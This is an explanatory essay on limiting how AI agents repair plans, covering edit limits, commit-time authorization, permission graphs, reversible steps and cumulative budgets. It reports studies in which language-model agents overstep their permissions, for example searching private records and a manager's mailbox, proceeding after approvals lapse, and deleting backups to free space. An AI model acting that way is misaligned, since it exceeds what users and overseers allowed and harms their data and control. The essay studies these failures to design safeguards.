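*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be in travel planning. Its system simulates the total price of many possible trips and selects a good one that should stay within budget at least 90% of the time. When the researchers simulated the selected trips again with fresh random prices, 22% failed that standard, because the system had favoured trips that happened to look cheap in the first simulation. Most failures were close to the limit. Of the trips within 0.5% of the budget, 81% failed, but none of those more than 2% below it did.

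Checking each trip on fresh prices before releasing it removed these failures without leaving fewer travellers with a plan, and so did a 2% safety margin. Neither could correct a wrong model of prices. When real prices varied 25% more widely than the system assumed, only 0.7% of its trips met the standard.

The same precautions make sense for weighted edits. A tester can re-simulate the executor's chosen repair under conditions that were not used to choose it, and the drafter can set $W$ somewhat below the harm people would accept. Neither precaution helps if the simulator leaves out the archives.

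A plain edit limit faces the same objection, because it also weights edits, giving each one a weight of 1. For harms too serious to risk underestimating, a barrier is better than any weight. If the executor's account has no permission to delete backups, it can't delete them even when the weight on deletion is too low.

### Approving the exact effect

Another approach is to approve particular effects instead of measuring distance. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls one version *commit-time authorization*. The service that makes a change, such as a storage server, refuses to make it without a current approval for that exact change. The service checks the approval when the change takes effect, not when the agent makes its plan.

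Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about agent products in which this kind of check was missing. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command in a different directory. In the other five, the product kept accepting an approval after the facts behind it had changed. In one of these, a user approved running a script, and the approval still worked after someone had rewritten the script. An edit limit wouldn't catch this, because the plan contains the same step before and after the rewrite, so the edit distance is 0.

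For a change to go through, one approval has to meet five conditions:

1. The approval is still in force.
2. The facts it was based on are still true.
3. Any steps that had to come first are complete.
4. The request matches the approved operation, target and contents exactly.
5. The part of the workflow making the request still has permission to act.

Suppose an engineer allows the executor to delete three archives because copies exist at another site. If somebody removes those copies, the second condition fails and the server refuses the deletion. If the executor asks to delete a fourth archive, the fourth condition fails.

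All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose one approval is still in force but relates to an old version of a file, while another relates to the current version but has been withdrawn. If the server let different approvals satisfy different conditions, it could accept a change that no valid approval covers. The server must also check the conditions and make the change in one indivisible operation, or someone could withdraw the approval after the check but before the change.

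Santos-Grueiro tested five language models on tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed partway through. The instructions told the models to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without a notice of the change, all five mostly went ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 tasks without a notice, but in only one with a notice. Notices therefore help, but an approval can change after the last one arrives.

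In another test, agents fixed software bugs and published the result. In some runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish after the agents had read it. With three of the models, a server that checked only the software's version accepted all 12 unauthorized releases. A server that also checked the permission accepted none of them, and it accepted all 12 releases in the runs where the permission was still in effect.

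For plan repairs, the main advantage of commit-time authorization is that it blocks unapproved effects by default. An edit limit would let the executor delete the archives unless someone had thought to forbid it. Commit-time authorization still relies on people describing effects fully. If an engineer approves "write the backup to disk B" and nobody knows that this will stop another team's nightly job, the server that checks approvals will allow the write. Every route to the protected data also has to go through that server.

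### Reopening only the affected permissions

Exact approvals can be tedious when something changes. If disk A is full, for example, the engineers may have to approve the whole migration again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, developed a way to reopen only the permissions that the change affects.

Their program keeps a graph of what the user has permitted, what reliable sources report, and what follows from the two, and it links each item to the items it depends on. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers and sets a maximum price of $100 for one of them. That permission covers an $80 fare. If the fare rises to $120, the program withdraws permission for that payment and asks whether the user wants to raise the limit. The other passenger's booking remains approved.

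The program also asks separately about some consequences. If a traveller uses a $500 non-refundable certificate for a $348 flight, the remaining $152 is lost. Approval to pay with the certificate doesn't cover that loss, so the program asks about it. In the database example, permission to free space on disk A likewise wouldn't cover losing every old backup.

Wang and colleagues tested each of three language models on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks. The models took an unsafe action in 75 of the 492 runs without the graph and in 8 with it. Success rates stayed the same or improved in five of the six combinations of model and task type, so the graph didn't reduce unsafe actions just by blocking the agents. When the researchers removed the separate approval of consequences from the airline tasks, the number of runs with an unsafe action rose from 6 to 18.

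They also built cases in which permissions changed repeatedly, and let the program ask for at most four missing items of information or approval per case. The graph method completed 91.7% of these cases safely. A version that discarded every earlier approval and started over completed only 25%, because it ran out of questions. The users were simulated, and someone had to write the links by hand. If nobody links the archives to anything, nothing prompts the program to ask about them.

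### Making each step less powerful

The methods so far restrict which edits the executor may make. Engineers can also change the plan and its surroundings so that a bad edit does less harm. This lowers $L$, the worst effect of a single edit, and therefore the earlier bound of $kL$.

The most useful way to limit effects is to make steps reversible. Step 7 of the database plan deletes the old database. If the engineers rewrite it to take the old database offline and keep it for 90 days, a faulty copy would be inconvenient but not disastrous. The wait has to be longer than people usually take to notice a problem. In the example, somebody discovers the corrupted records a month after the move, so a one-week wait wouldn't have helped.

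The archives could have the same protection if the server moved "deleted" files to a holding area for 90 days. If that area were on disk A, the executor would also have no reason to delete the archives, because deleting them wouldn't free any space for the backup.

Caps limit effects that nobody can reverse, such as payments. They work best when a bank or server enforces them, and they should apply to totals as well as single actions. If the only limit is $100 per payment, one edit could add a script that makes a hundred payments.

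These measures don't require anyone to predict which edit the executor will choose, so they protect against both mistakes and deliberate harm. But they use storage, money and time, and some effects can't be undone, such as an outsider reading a confidential file. Actions with such effects need approval beforehand. The browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied already asks its user before it takes an irreversible action.

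### A menu of approved repairs

The engineers can list the repairs they would accept and have the executor choose from that list instead of searching thousands of edited plans. For the migration, the list might contain "use disk B if disk A is full" and "repeat the copy if its check fails". The executor can still choose the best-scoring repair, but it can do no worse than the worst repair on the list, and a list of ten is short enough to test completely.

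An executor with a good alternative may also be less likely to get stuck. In the publishing tests, the instructions told agents to use a separate test server if they lost permission to publish to the main one. After a refusal, the three models used the test server in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other, as Santos-Grueiro reports. The test server had its own approval, so using it didn't extend the approval for the main server.

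The menu handles unexpected breakdowns poorly, and such a breakdown may be why the plan needs a repair. A quantilizer that draws from engineers' past repairs covers more situations, but allows some risk. An imitator that asks for help when its plausible theories disagree is safer, but needs someone available to answer. A menu can be combined with either, or with a rule that stops the executor when no item fits.

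Each item also needs conditions. For example, "use disk B" is a good repair if disk B is empty, but not if it holds another team's only copy of some data. The server should check those conditions when the executor uses the item, as it would for any other approval.

### Repairs that add up

A long job can break down several times, and a limit counted from the latest version of the plan starts afresh with each repair. After $n$ repairs of at most $k$ edits each, the only guarantee is

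$$d(p_n, p_0) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(p_i, p_{i-1}) \le nk$$

Replacing all eight steps of the database plan is a distance of 16 by the standard count, because it removes eight actions and adds eight. With a limit of 3 per repair, six repairs made before the job starts can replace the whole plan that people approved, even though each one passes. The rule should therefore measure each repaired plan's distance from the approved plan.

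The comparison also has to include the steps that have already run. Otherwise, the executor could insert a step that deletes the archives, run it, and then compare only the remaining steps with the approved ones. These would match, so the distance would be back at 0.

Counting edits from the original plan doesn't stop effects from adding up. Dev and colleagues studied a related problem, in which separate programs plan a trip's activities, budget and packing. Each program follows its own rules, but activities, flights and hotels share one budget. Among requests that had a budget and for which a suitable plan existed, 20.7% of the plans broke a shared limit when the programs ran one after another. The study didn't involve repeated repairs, but three repairs that each look affordable can together exceed a budget in the same way.

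Dividing the budget in advance worked badly. When each cost had to stay within its own 90% bound, the system found a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% when it applied one bound to the total. Treating the costs as independent was worse. Flight and hotel prices tend to rise together, so 92% of the resulting plans were too likely to go over budget. For repairs, it is better to keep running totals of money spent, data deleted and minutes of outage for the whole job, and to check each new repair against what is left of each limit.

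One repair can also invalidate the approval for the next. In a test by Santos-Grueiro, all five models sent two changes together, both approved for version 7 of a record. The first change created version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. The ordinary software made both changes, while the protected server refused the second. Approvals for risky actions should expire after one use, or the executor could delete a file, then reuse the same approval to delete it again after somebody restores it.

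### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Writing these limits into the executor's instructions may not be enough. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents exceed their permissions when nobody is trying to trick them. In one case, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent has the contact details it needs but also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox.

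The Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's permissions. Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, more capable models generally overstepped more often, and the most capable did so in 43% to 61% of runs. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without it.

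The benchmark is a stress test, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, and it didn't test edit limits. But it suggests that a capable executor may break a repair rule simply because that helps with the task. The most common violation was collecting too much data. A rule about deletions and payments wouldn't prevent that, so a repair rule should also limit what the executor may read.

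Cao and colleagues tried separating planning from execution with four models, which reduced overstepping in three of them but didn't solve the problem. In one model, overstepping fell from 61% of runs to 8%, but mainly because the agent accomplished less. Its success rate in the runs where it stayed within its permissions fell from 94% to 23%.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate: agents exceeded their permissions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs on tasks based on 44 real incidents. Telling them to reason for longer made almost no difference. The rate was 14.0% when agents consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't. Asking may have helped, but the agents that asked may also have been more careful in other ways. Either way, a server that refuses forbidden actions is a better safeguard than an instruction not to attempt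 them.

### A rule for the full disk

Before approving the database plan, the engineers rewrite step 7 so that the old database goes offline for 90 days instead of disappearing. They also set up the storage server to refuse any deletion without a specific approval. They then adopt this repair rule:

1. **Approved repair.** If disk A is full, the executor may put the backup on disk B and check it there, provided disk B will still have a fifth of its space free.
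2. **Edit limit.** The executor may change, add or remove at most two steps over the whole job, including approved repairs and steps that have already run. It may use only actions on a fixed list, read only the data they need, and keep the approved steps in order.
3. **New approval.** The executor must ask before it deletes or overwrites data, drops a backup or a check, or spends more than $50 in total on repairs. The approval covers one exact effect, and the server checks it when the change takes hold.
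4. **Stopping.** If no permitted repair works before users switch to the new server, the executor reopens the old database and asks for help. After the switch, it leaves users where they are and asks.
5. **Records.** The servers send the engineers a list of every change and its effect.

When disk A turns out to be full, the executor can consider the 18 working repairs from the earlier test that use up to two edits. Fifteen delete the archives, one makes no backup, and one makes a backup without checking it. These 17 all need a new approval. The remaining repair, a checked backup on disk B, is on the approved list, so the executor can make it at once, even if deleting the archives would have scored ten times higher.

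The move affects one later permission, the one for step 7. The engineers allowed that step only if a checked backup exists, so the permission lapses when the backup on disk A fails and returns once the backup on disk B passes its check. Nobody has to approve the copy or the switch to the new server again.

If disk B is full too, the executor reopens the old database, and the company's users go back to work while the engineers decide. The executor might ask to delete the three oldest archives. If so, it must tell the engineers that no other backup on disk A goes back as far. If they know that copies exist at another site, they can approve deleting those three files for as long as the copies exist. The migration then starts again from step 1, because users have changed the database in the meantime.

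Suppose instead that the backup on disk B works, users reach the new server, and the reporting tool then fails at step 8. The executor could send the report by email, but that would be a third edit, so it has to ask. Asking is a small nuisance for the engineers, but it doesn't keep anyone waiting for the database.
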